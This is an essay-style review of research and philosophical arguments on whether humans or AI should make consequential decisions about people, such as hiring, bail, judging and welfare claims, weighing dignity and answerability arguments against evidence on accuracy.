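These experiments predate ChatGPT, but later research supports their general result, at least for work. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. People thought algorithmic decisions were less just and less trustworthy than human ones, and were less attracted to employers that used them. The average effect was small. The correlation between algorithmic decision-making and people's ratings of how respectfully they were treated was about −0.21, so whether the decider was an algorithm or a human explained about 4 percent of the variation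 in those ratings.

People's opinions of the system were clearly worse when it decided alone, but not when it only assisted a person. Their opinions of the employer fell about equally in both cases. Keeping a manager involved may therefore make a decision more acceptable without making the employer more attractive.

Experiments also find that people react badly when a language model makes a decision that affects someone else. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Participants judged the divisions less socially appropriate overall when a language model made them than when a person did. In an online experiment with 3,552 people, players of similar games became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decisions. According to PsyPost,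 players who did not know whether they were dealing with ChatGPT or a person behaved as they would with a person. This suggests that players were reacting more to the idea of a machine deciding than to what it decided.

Children can react in the same way. In *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang, Fan and Qi (2026) asked 250 Chinese pupils, aged 13 on average, to imagine that either their maths teacher or an AI system had marked their homework. Those who imagined the teacher considered the decision fairer and were more willing to accept it. However, only one class received each version of the story, so some of the difference may have come from the classes themselves.

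None of these newer experiments repeated the 2022 questions about dignity with a conversational chatbot. The "AI algorithm" in the older stories analysed data and produced a result. A current model could ask an employee about a gap in her record and reconsider after hearing her answer. This might satisfy the British participant who missed a sense of negotiation, but it might also make the experience worse if the employee felt she was pleading with a machine.

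### Why some people prefer a machine

Many people expect a machine to be less prejudiced than a person. In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) ran six experiments with 2,794 participants, using situations such as disputes between employees or the allocation of resources at work. When a decision went against them, people thought it was fairer and reacted less negatively if AI, rather than a person, had made it. They believed a machine has no emotions, so they had less reason to suspect it had decided out of dislike. Some participants in Bankins and colleagues' study similarly worried about managers who play favourites.

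This advantage can disappear when people learn more about AI. Choi and Chao found that reminding people of AI's possible biases reduced the difference in perceived fairness. They also describe earlier research in which people who expected discrimination preferred an algorithm to a human evaluator until they learned that the algorithm had been trained on past human judgements. An applicant who has often faced prejudice may therefore have good reason to avoid a human interviewer but be wrong to expect better treatment from the software.

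A machine may also spare people shame, as it would for the Swiss woman who wanted a robot to bathe her. Paul Formosa suggested in Hospital + Healthcare's *AI in health* (2022) that patients might be more comfortable with AI when they fear being judged for conditions such as a mental illness or a disease caused by smoking. He called this a subject for future research.

Some direct evidence comes from a student thesis on customer service. Schmitt (2025) compared AI and human agents in two experiments, one on help with shopping and one on responses to poor service. Customers felt less judged by the AI agents, but they were no more willing to buy something or forgive the company. The same relief may not extend to patients in a clinic, who have more to hide but may also want more sympathy.

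People are also willing to let AI make choices for them. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 520 participants discussed an upcoming personal decision with one of three current models or with what they believed was a person. Those talking to an AI asked it to decide for them in 13.9 percent of their messages, compared with 8.1 percent among those who believed they were talking to a person. In the ChatGPT games, participants let the model decide for them about 40 percent of the time, and were especially likely to do so when the other player would not find out. Someone may therefore like delegating their own decisions to AI and still resent it when another person delegates a decision about them. A job applicant also cannot ignore a rejection the way they could ignore a chatbot's advice about which job to take.

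### Outcome, explanation, the chance to speak and the decider

A rejected applicant may be upset by the rejection itself, a poor explanation, the lack of any chance to reply, or the use of a machine. These causes call for different remedies, so it helps to separate them.

The outcome affects how people judge the decision. In the work study, participants who received good news tended to praise the decision for being based on data, while those who received bad news were more likely to call the same data irrelevant or incomplete. A human decider also seems to add the most when the news is good. *Thumbs Up or Down*, which reports eleven studies of consumers, found that people reacted less positively when an algorithm accepted their application than when a person did. The difference was smaller for rejections, which managers had not expected. People found it easier to see an acceptance as a reflection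 on themselves when it came from a person.

Choi and Chao's finding that AI seems fairer when it delivers bad news may be compatible with the finding that AI makes people feel like objects. If an algorithm turns a man down for promotion, he may be confident that nobody held a grudge against him and still feel that nobody considered him as a person.

Explanations have had mixed effects. Binns and colleagues followed their interviews with two online experiments. In the first, 325 people each saw one style of explanation throughout, or none. The style generally didn't affect how fair they thought the decisions were. In the second, 65 people saw four styles side by side. They responded worst to explanations that compared the applicant with a similar past customer, and better to those that stated what would have changed the result, such as a higher income. One interviewee liked this last style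 because it gave the rejected applicant alternatives.

Among the Chinese pupils, explanations increased the teacher's advantage over AI in perceived fairness. Zhang and colleagues had expected explanations to matter, but other research they cite had found that good ones could remove such a gap. The explanation pupils received was only a short note on missing steps in their working. They may have seen it as attention from a teacher but as a standard message from a machine, although differences between the four classes could also account for the result.

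Few of these experiments let people express their views. Binns and colleagues dropped a standard question about whether people had been able to do so, partly because it made little sense for a decision by a computer. A separate experiment on loan approvals found that the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. If this is typical, an applicant gains more from being able to challenge a refusal than from knowing that someone is supervising the system.

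The ratings in the table show that it still matters whether a human or an AI decides when everything else is equal. But dividing decisions into "human" and "AI" may be too simple. Formosa points out that a patient may feel dehumanized if AI records her symptoms, diagnoses her and chooses her treatment, yet feel quite differently if a doctor listens to her, consults the AI and explains the result. The AI's diagnosis could be the same in both cases.

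### Feeling respected and being respected

These experiments measure people's sense of dignity, mostly by asking them to imagine a decision. No participant in the 2022 studies actually lost a job or was denied a kidney as part of the research. Real decisions might provoke stronger feelings, or people might get used to automated ones, as most have with cash machines.

People's feelings about a decision, even when accurately reported, do not show how the decider treated them. A manager may approve a woman's promotion without reading her file, and she may feel respected because she got what she wanted. Another manager may study a man's record, listen to his objections and reject him for good reasons, yet he may feel insulted. Only the second manager showed recognition respect. Researchers therefore cannot use people's ratings to answer the philosophical question of whether a machine could ever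 show it.

Organizations could also make their decisions seem fairer without making them fairer. Binns and colleagues warn that some explanations might make decisions seem fairer only by exploiting people's biases. A company could give its rejection software a warm voice and a human name, and applicants might rate it highly while having no way to correct a mistake in their records.

People's feelings still matter, because a patient who feels treated like an object has suffered some harm even if her doctor meant well. She may also be less willing to follow good advice. But to find out whether an agency respects its applicants, researchers would also need to check what its officials do, including whether they read objections and can change the result.

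## Why might a human decision matter if the AI is just as accurate?

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote one of the first chatbots, and was alarmed by suggestions in medical journals that clinics could treat patients with better versions of it. He later argued that computers ought not to do certain jobs, however capable they become. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh comes close to the opposite view about judging. He would have a panel of expert lawyers compare a machine's judgments with those of human judges. If the machine's were at least as persuasive, he would let it decide cases, because he cares about the result, not the process. Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses both men and sides largely with Weizenbaum.

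Many people would object to a machine even if it passed Volokh's test, or a similar one in medicine or welfare. Village, an Irish magazine, quotes someone who would accept a cheap AI tool for a £500 dispute over a used car, but not for sending a person to prison or taking children into care. Six arguments could explain this reaction. They all assume that the machine is accurate, so examples of biased or mistaken software do not support them. Even if the arguments are sound, better outcomes might outweigh the losses they describe.

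### Recognition

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, considers decisions such as sentencing someone to life in prison or refusing to pay for a life-saving treatment. She holds that the decision should come from a person who appreciates what it means for that particular life, which she calls bearing the moral weight. She is mainly concerned with people who have duties to each other because of their roles, such as judges and defendants or doctors and patients, though philosophers have made similar arguments about weapons that choose whom to kill. Her argument has four steps:

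1. Everyone has a claim to recognition respect, simply as a person.
2. Someone who makes a life-changing decision about another person shows this respect only by grasping what it means for that person and taking responsibility for it.
3. A machine can do neither.
4. Leaving the decision to a machine therefore denies the person recognition respect, even if the decision is correct.

Many human officials do not meet the standard in the second premise. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary* (Tamez and Symons, 2026), Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, said he retired partly because other judges treated people without lawyers badly, often with disdain. A defendant who gets four minutes with a bored judge does not receive recognition respect either, so it is unclear what he would lose if a machine decided instead.

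Tasioulas answers that people can at least hope for better from a human judge, whereas it makes no sense to hope that a machine will act out of fellow feeling. Susienka adds that turning to AI to escape bad officials means giving up on improving them. This is a good reply to a government deciding how to run its courts over the next thirty years, but it is less useful to the defendant who faces the bored judge this afternoon. Susienka partly accepts this, since she would not stop people who have suffered biased treatment from choosing an AI judge.

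The second premise is compatible with the ideal of a detached judge. Advocate's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* lists emotional discipline among the qualities people want in a judge, who should set personal sympathies aside. A judge can do this and still take a woman's situation seriously, for example by understanding what prison will do to her children even if he sends her there.

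It is harder to say what the judge's understanding adds if the sentence is the same. If a judge lies awake over a case but shows no sign of it in court, the defendant is no better off than with a judge who lost no sleep. Susienka's view is more convincing if bearing the weight includes conduct the defendant can see, such as listening to her and telling her the sentence in person. A machine could imitate some of this conduct, so the argument depends on whether the imitation would have any value.

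Critics may think the third premise assumes what Susienka needs to prove. She grants that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she thinks they cannot take moral responsibility because they have no self-consciousness or emotions and do not share human vulnerability. Although nobody has a reliable test of whether a machine understands what prison means to a prisoner, this is a reasonable view of present systems but a weaker basis for a permanent rule.

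Susienka therefore also argues that even an AI that could bear the moral weight would lack the relationships that give people obligations to each other. However, a judge usually hasn't met the defendant before the case, and owes him a fair hearing because the state appointed her to give one. If a machine could take responsibility, the state could presumably appoint it too. To rule that out, Susienka would need to rely on something an appointment can't create, such as the judge and defendant both being human.

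### Answerability

Tasioulas is mainly concerned that nobody would be answerable for an AI's decision. In his sense, someone is answerable for a decision if they can justify it and stand behind it as their own.

1. People under official power have a claim to a decider who answers to them for the particular decision.
2. Only someone who can weigh reasons and commit to a decision can answer for it.
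3. A machine cannot make such a commitment.
4. The people who design and install the machine answer for the system in general, but not for each decision.
5. An accurate machine therefore leaves people without an answerable decider.

This is different from the better-known problem of responsibility gaps, a term that Andreas Matthias coined in 2004. A hospital program that keeps learning from new patients might one day miss a fatal infection. If its developers could not have predicted the mistake and the doctor had no reason to suspect it, no person can fairly be held responsible, and it makes no sense to punish a program. A law could require the hospital to compensate the family regardless of fault, but they would still have no one to blame.

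The problem Tasioulas raises remains even when the AI is right. If it correctly denies a father custody of his children, there may be no wrong to answer for, but nobody can tell him that they considered what he said or explain why they decided against him. The company that built it can only tell him how the system handles fathers in general.

Volokh rejects the first premise. He thinks a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable only as means to good decisions, so a machine that makes equally good decisions doesn't need them. In reply, Tasioulas points out that people often want their day in court even when they expect to lose. He also cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge to an algorithm even when they knew the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. The offenders' preference is weak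 evidence, since some may have hoped that a human would be more lenient.

Juries pose a problem for Tasioulas's argument. They deliberate in secret and usually give no reasons, yet many people regard a jury trial as the fairest kind. Tamez and Symons suggest that courts tolerate this secrecy because they trust the procedure and can tell who is responsible for the verdict. If so, people may not need every decision-maker to justify the decision to them, and the first premise is too strong as stated.

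Where people do expect reasons, a machine has to do more than write a plausible explanation. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) describes a program that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. Its answers may have been mostly right, but for a reason that did not justify them. Another program, Lex Machina, predicts the results of American patent cases from data such as the names of the judges and law firms. A court could not defend a ruling on those grounds. A language model can write a fluent legal opinion for such a prediction, but the opinion would be a rationalization if its reasons had played no part in the result. Human judges rationalize too, as Tasioulas acknowledges, so the difference between them and machines may be one of degree.

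The preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* raises the further problem that a company may retrain or replace a model before an appeal, leaving no lasting decision-maker to answer for the judgment. A court could solve part of this by keeping a copy of the model, which would still respond to questions after a human judge had retired or died. But even if the copy produced the same output again, that would not show that it had ever committed itself to the decision.

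Having a human deliver the machine's verdict restores answerability only if she has judged the case herself. A judge who reads the file, tests the machine's reasons and is free to disagree can honestly call the decision her own, even if the machine reached it first. A judge who only reads out the result passes on the machine's decision, as do the Australian officials who formally approve care classifications but may not choose a different one. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for systems they only partly control.

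Recognition and answerability are therefore compatible with using AI as an adviser, provided that a human still makes the decision. Human approvers may not always manage this under time pressure.

### Reversible roles

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) makes an argument that fits juries better: people who make decisions in a democracy should themselves be vulnerable to the effects of such decisions.

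1. Citizens are equals, so whoever judges others should be liable to face the same kind of judgement.
2. A machine cannot stand trial or suffer punishment as a human being does.
3. A machine should therefore not judge people in criminal trials.

Jurors who convict a neighbour of theft know that other citizens could one day decide whether to convict them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson see this as a form of self-rule, because citizens judge one another as equals. They suggest, half seriously, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges once robots can also be put on trial. Being judged by equals may explain why people accept verdicts from juries that give no reasons.

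Under this argument, an AI that could never be in the defendant's position would be unfit to judge, even if it were wise and compassionate. Susienka's argument depends instead on what a machine can understand.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that reversible roles are a means to other ends, which an AI judge might achieve differently. One such end could be to prevent judges from imposing on others what they would never accept for themselves. This matters for human judges, who might favour their own class or friends. A machine with no interests of its own would have no reason to favour anyone, though its owners might.

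Self-rule is harder to achieve by other means because it consists of citizens judging each other. But this argument supports juries much better than professional judges, most of whom belong to a small, highly educated group. Some judges are also unlikely ever to face the kind of case they decide. A citizen who hears asylum claims will not have to claim asylum in her own country, and a judge with a large house and a pension is unlikely to be evicted. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only that the roles of judge and judged be reversible in some "meaningful sense". If the asylum judge doesn't meet that standard, their principle counts against much human judging. If she meets it just because she also lives under the law, the standard is weaker than it seems.

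People also disagree about whether human or automated decisions do more for equality. Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, notes that power over someone's fate implies a higher rank, so letting machines make important decisions may suggest to some people that machines rank above humans. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue instead that automation can make people freer and more equal by removing officials' discretion. A woman who has to please a housing clerk to get a flat has good reason to feel like his inferior, and a fixed formula would free her from that. But someone writes the formula and can change it, so the power may pass from a clerk she can argue with to people she never meets.

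### Individual judgement

People also often complain that machines put them into categories. Susienka imagines a system that judges her by her postcode, her parents' actions or her odds of recovery. She objects, "I deserve a judgment about my case".

1. Someone facing a life-changing decision has a claim to a judgement about her as an individual.
2. A machine only applies statistical patterns that it found in data about other people.
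3. A human being can judge the individual.
4. A human being should therefore make the decision.

The contrast between the second and third premises is doubtful, because people also rely on generalizations. A judge who grants bail to a woman because she has a job and small children relies on the belief that such people seldom flee. A surgeon who recommends an operation is thinking of how earlier patients fared. Their generalizations are often vaguer than a computer's and harder for others to check. Susienka goes too far when she writes that probability gives no information about an individual case, since a patient has good reason to take a treatment that saved nine out of ten similar patients.

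A better version of the complaint is that people are entitled to be judged on evidence of what they did, such as testimony or a recording. Suppose that 95 of 100 prisoners attacked a guard while the other five tried to stop them. It would be unjust for a court to convict one of the hundred just because he was 95 percent likely to be guilty, even though the same reasoning would be right about most of the others. But a human judge could commit this injustice too, and a machine could avoid it by examining a recording. The rule against it limits the grounds for a decision, whoever makes it, just as a rule against sentencing people by postcode should apply to judges as well as software.

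Statistics may also cover only part of what a decision involves. Tasioulas criticizes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for defending algorithms in bail decisions by looking only at how well they predict whether someone will flee or reoffend. Judges also have to consider how serious the charge is, how strong the evidence is and what will happen to the person's dependants. A machine that predicts risk perfectly but ignores the dependants is less accurate than a good judge, because predicting risk is only part of deciding bail.

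The remaining objection is the feeling that statistical treatment ignores who someone is. Susienka quotes Nassim JafariNaimi on a thought experiment in which pushing a "fat man" in front of a runaway trolley would save several other people. The man is just a heavy object in the story until JafariNaimi replaces him with "my fat teenage brother". The change adds no useful information about the trolley, but it makes the reader recognise the victim as somebody. A human official who sees only a file number fails to give that recognition, just as a machine does. The individual-judgement argument is therefore a good reason to control what evidence deciders use, but it adds little to the case for human deciders.

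### Mercy and the power to question the rule

Even a perfectly just machine might lack mercy, which means treating someone more leniently than they deserve. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, connect mercy to the idea of reversible roles:

1. A humane legal system needs mercy.
2. Showing mercy means responding to someone as a person whose place one could have been in.
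3. A machine could never have been in the offender's place.
4. A machine therefore cannot show mercy, even if it gives lenient sentences.

They conclude that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarizes a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, makes the weaker claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate" because legal rules cannot fully explain it. Tasioulas thinks mercy is not especially resistant to rules, because programmers could have a machine take into account good reasons for mercy, such as an offender's remorse or abusive childhood. But he thinks the same lenient sentence would still mean something different coming from a machine, because it would not express one human being's sympathy for another.

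A prisoner might not care whether a person or a machine decided to release him two years early, since he gains the same two years with his family either way. The difference Tasioulas describes is still real. A man whose remorse moved a judge has had a response from another person, unlike a man released early because the prison was full. But most prisoners would surely choose leniency from a machine over a full sentence from a sympathetic judge.

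The first premise has long been controversial as well. Kant thought that mercy towards criminals was, with narrow exceptions, the greatest injustice. A modern critic could add that judges find it easiest to imagine themselves in the place of people like them. A judge who has driven home after too much wine may see himself in a drunk driver but not in a burglar. Discretion can produce very uneven results. Tasioulas cites figures from the American asylum system, where one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. Guidelines could make mercy fairer, but the more precise they are, the more easily a machine could follow them.

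Human judges can also change the rules they apply. *Navigating the Tension Between the Rule of Law and Judicial Discretion* (Simon, 2026) lists the gradual development of the law as one benefit of letting judges use their discretion. Susienka, drawing on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, makes the more radical point that deciding what the law requires does not settle whether anyone should obey it.

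1. Some laws are unjust, or have cruel effects that their authors did not foresee.
2. People who apply a law see its effects and can object, refuse or press for change.
3. A machine that accurately applies the law as it stands will do none of this.
4. Automation therefore removes a check on bad laws.

Susienka's examples include jurors who acquit people despite the law, and Americans who defied the Fugitive Slave Act, which required the return of people who had escaped slavery.

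The third premise can be challenged because engineers could design a machine to report cruel results or even criticize the law. It might do so more reliably than officials, many of whom have enforced terrible laws without complaint. But a government that wanted the cruel results could turn off the reports. It can dismiss a clerk, but it cannot turn off the clerk's conscience. Enforcing an unjust law normally takes thousands of people, some of whom will refuse or work slowly. With enough automation, a handful of operators could enforce it.

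This is perhaps the best reason to keep people involved in applying the law, and it holds even if most officials are not brave or kind. However, it supports human involvement more as a safeguard against the abuse of power than as respect for each person. Officials who can obstruct bad laws can also obstruct good ones. In the American South, local registrars used their discretion for decades to keep Black citizens from voting.

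### The decider's own dignity

The last argument, from Susienka, is that people lose something when they hand their decisions over to AI, even if the people they would have judged do not.

1. Using moral judgement and helping to govern one's society are part of a life worthy of human dignity.
2. People lose these capacities if they do not use them.
3. Leaving consequential decisions to machines gives people fewer chances to use them.
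4. It therefore damages the dignity of the people who hand the decisions over.

She draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought democracies break down when people feel shut out and lose their sense of "effective responsibility". Social dignity is at risk here. Tamez and Symons argue that judges earn much of their standing by giving reasons, and could lose that standing if their job became overseeing machines.

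Tamez and Symons also fear that judges who rely on AI will become worse at legal reasoning, but the evidence they cite comes from education, not courts. They accept that it can be good for some social roles to lose dignity. Judges' prestige is useful to the public if it helps people trust fair decisions, but the public has no duty to preserve it for the judges' sake.

*Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) describes how people who leave hard choices to AI can lose a chance to shape who they are, even if their skills don't decline. In its example, a person must choose between working as a musician, which offers more artistic pleasure, and as an accountant, which offers more financial security. Neither job seems better. If they were equal, another $500 a year for the accountant would make accounting the better choice, but for many people it would not. The philosopher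 Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. To choose between them, a person has to commit to one kind of life, and that commitment helps to make her who she is. If an algorithm picked the job for her, she would lose the chance to make that commitment.

If Kozlovski is right, a machine cannot be "just as accurate" at such choices, because they have no correct answer. Some public decisions may also lack a correct answer, such as whether scarce treatment should go to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most. That would give citizens a good reason to set the policy themselves, but it is less clear that a human must also apply it to every patient. Judges, however, should not use sentencing to express what kind of people they want to be.

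The same worry applies to the argument as a whole. Using a patient mainly to give his doctor practice in moral judgement would come close to treating him as a mere means. Doctors do need practice to notice when a machine goes wrong, which protects later patients, but that reason concerns accuracy. People can also exercise responsibility elsewhere, for example by serving on juries or deciding which machines their government may use. A doctor who no longer has to interpret scans might spend the time talking to patients about what they want.

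For these reasons, the argument works better for a society's decisions taken together than for any one of them. Tasioulas suggests that people may have a right to live in a society where humans make enough of the consequential decisions, with each society largely free to choose which ones. One country might automate tax assessments and keep human judges for criminal trials, while another might have people assess more of its taxes and let software settle small civil claims. A taxpayer in the first country could not claim that automation violated his dignity merely because a person would have assessed him in the second.

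## Would a right to a good decision serve people better?

A family wrongly refused food aid may take little comfort from knowing that a human, not a machine, made the decision. Several legal scholars argue that people would do better with a right to a good decision, whoever or whatever makes it. According to Huq, Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, the city gave up the tool under pressure from residents, went back to human judgement, and found far fewer defective pipes.

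### Huq's well-calibrated machine decision

Huq confines his argument to decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those on welfare claims and bail. He would not let machines decide most trials or questions with an ethical component. Within those limits, he finds no good general reason for a right to a human decision.

Huq thinks accuracy does not justify a right to a human decision, because machines usually make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that both can do. A more promising ground is that people want to give their side of the story. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq accepts that this was unjust, but he thinks that a human check on every decision might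 cause more mistakes than it corrects, which he calls "undue process". If a machine gets five cases in 100 wrong, and a reviewer corrects two of them but wrongly reverses three good decisions, there are now six mistakes, and the review has cost money too.

He also takes seriously the fear that automation concentrates power in governments and large companies, but he doubts that scattered individuals could correct the imbalance by each demanding a human decision. This is a good objection to a right to opt out. It is a weaker objection to keeping human officials in every case, because the officials themselves would then be the check on power.

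Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one from a tool that does not rely on flawed data, performs as well as the industry's standards require, and respects due process, privacy and equality. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly, to mean that if a tool gives people a 70 percent risk of something, it should happen to about 70 percent of them. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq argues for enforcing this right through audits or an ombudsman instead of individual appeals. In 2020, for example, British authorities cancelled school exams and used data to predict grades. If the predictions favoured wealthy schools, as critics alleged, appeals could have made matters worse, because wealthy families would have been the most likely to challenge grades that were too low and nobody would have challenged grades that were too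 high.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a similar pattern in American regulation, where procedures for public participation give most of the influence to organizations with the money and experience to use them.

But the right Huq proposes would not have done much for Taylor. Even if an audit had found that the background check was right about 98 percent of applicants, she would still have had no home. When a good system gets a person's case wrong, she needs someone to correct it.

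### A right to a machine

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese agrees with Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, and adds that many people already like fully automated systems. Customers who use eBay's automated dispute-settlement tool are more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. Coglianese expects that people may eventually claim a right to machine decisions instead of calling for human ones. But disputes over online purchases are poor evidence of what people want when the government may take their home.

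Lobel's *Automation Rights* (2024) proposes such a right, along with a duty to use AI wherever it outperforms people. She points out that lawmakers have written many bans on AI and almost no requirements to use it. In her view, they judge machines by their failures and overlook how often humans fail. She would compare humans and machines on how well they perform, how many people they can serve, how well anyone can understand them, how easily their failures can be traced, how fast they improve, and who is liable. In some cases she would forbid human intervention. There is a precedent in aviation, where aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical distance between them if they use autopilot.

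In one of her examples, automation would directly raise people's social dignity. Many Americans with old criminal records have a legal right to clear them, but must complete paperwork first. If the state cleared the records automatically, people would not have to plead for something the law already grants them.

Lobel's argument works best where everyone agrees on the goal. Nobody wants aircraft to collide, so the safer method is better. People disagree much more about what makes a good bail decision, and a machine can outperform a judge only on a measure that somebody has chosen.

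### Humans before, after and above the loop

Engineers say an automated system has a "human in the loop" when a person takes part in each decision it makes. European data-protection law relies heavily on this idea. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl examined the aims of the European right, which include accurate decisions and individual dignity, and concluded that the right "has failed on all counts".

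Adams-Prassl gave his reasons in more detail in a 2025 outline, *Should we ban automated decisions?* European courts and regulators contradict each other even on when a decision counts as solely automated. One rule also has to cover consumer credit, hospitals, welfare offices and workplaces, so it is either too vague or too rigid. Adding a person can also do harm. He cites what the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it by assuming that a human and a machine together will have the strengths of both, although they may have the weaknesses of both.

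He would move people to other points in the process. Humans "before the loop" help shape a system before anyone uses it, humans "after the loop" hear challenges to individual decisions, and humans "above the loop" regularly review its overall effects. Australia's Robodebt scheme could have benefited from all three. Casual workers could have warned the agency beforehand that averaging would misrepresent their incomes. An official with the power to cancel debts could have looked at a worker's payslips, and someone reviewing the whole scheme could have asked why so many debts were wrong.

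Despite his verdict, Adams-Prassl keeps the right to challenge a decision and would still consider banning the automation of particular decisions, such as dismissing a worker. He rejects a single rule for all decisions. His position is closer to that of many defenders of human decisions than to Lobel's.

### How often people and machines are wrong

The best-known evidence for the critics comes from bail hearings in New York City, where judges decide whether to release people who are awaiting trial. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained an algorithm on past cases. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Of the high-risk defendants they released, 56 percent failed to appear in court and police rearrested 63 percent. In a simulation, a court that followed the algorithm could have either reduced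 missed court dates by up to about 25 percent without jailing more people, or jailed up to about 42 percent fewer people with no more missed dates. Such an algorithm could have greatly improved the social dignity of the thousands of people waiting in jail for trials they would have attended.

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined how another tool, a commercial program called COMPAS, predicted reoffending in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the program had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The company that made COMPAS replied that defendants with high scores were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

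Both claims could be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 200 of 1,000 in another. A program flags 60 percent of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it flags 500 people, 200 of them wrongly, which is 40 percent of those who would not reoffend. In the second it flags 200 people, 80 of them wrongly, which is 10 percent of those who would not reoffend. No one can remove this gap without making the score mean different things for the two groups, unless the program is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

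Huq rightly argues that going back to judges would not solve this, since judges may make more errors and those errors can fall just as unequally. But that does not support Lobel's claim that tools like COMPAS have been shown to reduce racial bias overall. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that people recruited online, with little or no expertise in criminal justice, predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. The New York study's evidence in favor of a well-made algorithm does not extend to every product on the market.

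More recent evidence comes from debt cases. When someone does not respond to a lawsuit over a debt, an American court can give the creditor a default judgment, which may lead to deductions from the debtor's wages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 such judgments in Los Angeles. The court should have refused 4 percent of them and reduced the amount in another 10 percent. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. Defendants respond in only 6 percent of the court's debt cases, so most are not there to point out a mistake.

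The researchers then gave similar cases to 66 law students, who had up to ten minutes per case. Some worked alone and others saw recommendations from an AI assistant, with quotations from the case files. The AI alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven legal checks. One check was whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. Unaided students got this right 78 percent of the time, the AI 87 percent and students with the AI 88 percent. Students with the AI did best on six of the seven checks and were about a quarter faster than the unaided students. These results count against relying on people alone, but also against Lobel's more drastic idea of keeping people out of the decision.

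AI can also be more consistent in applying legal rules. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had already decided. Precedent strongly affected the model, while a sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. In another experiment, which Eric Posner described in a 2026 lecture, AI models applied the rules on which state's law governs a dispute without a mistake. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

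AI has done badly on other legal tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public-procurement appeal board. GPT-4.1 scored up to 88 percent on the knowledge questions, but the models failed the written judgment, with less than 40 percent of their legal reasoning correct. The Los Angeles assistant also used GPT-4.1, so the same model could check documents against a list better than law students and still write a judgment that would have disqualified a human candidate. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the failure is better evidence of how uneven one system can be than of what AI can do now.

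The evidence on welfare is thinner. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates an AI that flags caseworkers' mistakes in American food aid. The simulation assumes that the AI can detect certain mistakes and that human reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors they examine, so it shows only how such a system might be worthwhile.

### An invented example

Imagine that 10,000 people apply for a benefit and all are entitled to it. Human officials would wrongly refuse 8 percent of them, and a machine 5 percent. In both cases, 30 percent of those refused appeal, and 80 percent of the appeals succeed.

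| | Human officials | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused at first | 800 | 500 |
| Appeal | 240 | 150 |
| Win their appeal | 192 | 120 |
| Still without the benefit | 608 | 380 |

Choosing human officials leaves 228 more people without money they are owed. Better access to appeals could close the gap, but only if more than half of the people whom officials wrongly refused appealed and won, compared with 24 percent in the example. Even with no appeals against the machine's decisions, 500 people would go without the benefit, still fewer than the 608 under human officials.

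A defender of human decisions cannot tell the 228 people who were wrongly turned away that they at least received recognition or had someone to answer for the decision. The officials probably did not consider their cases very well. The other applicants may have gained something from dealing with a person, but it is hard to see why a small gain for many people should cost a few their rent.

We could imagine asking the applicants, before any of them knows who will be unlucky, whether they would accept an extra 2.3 percent risk of wrongly losing the benefit to have a human decide. Most would probably choose the machine for a benefit that pays for food, but more of them might prefer a person for a small grant towards a garden shed. A right to opt out would let each applicant choose, though those who chose officials would need to know about the higher risk.

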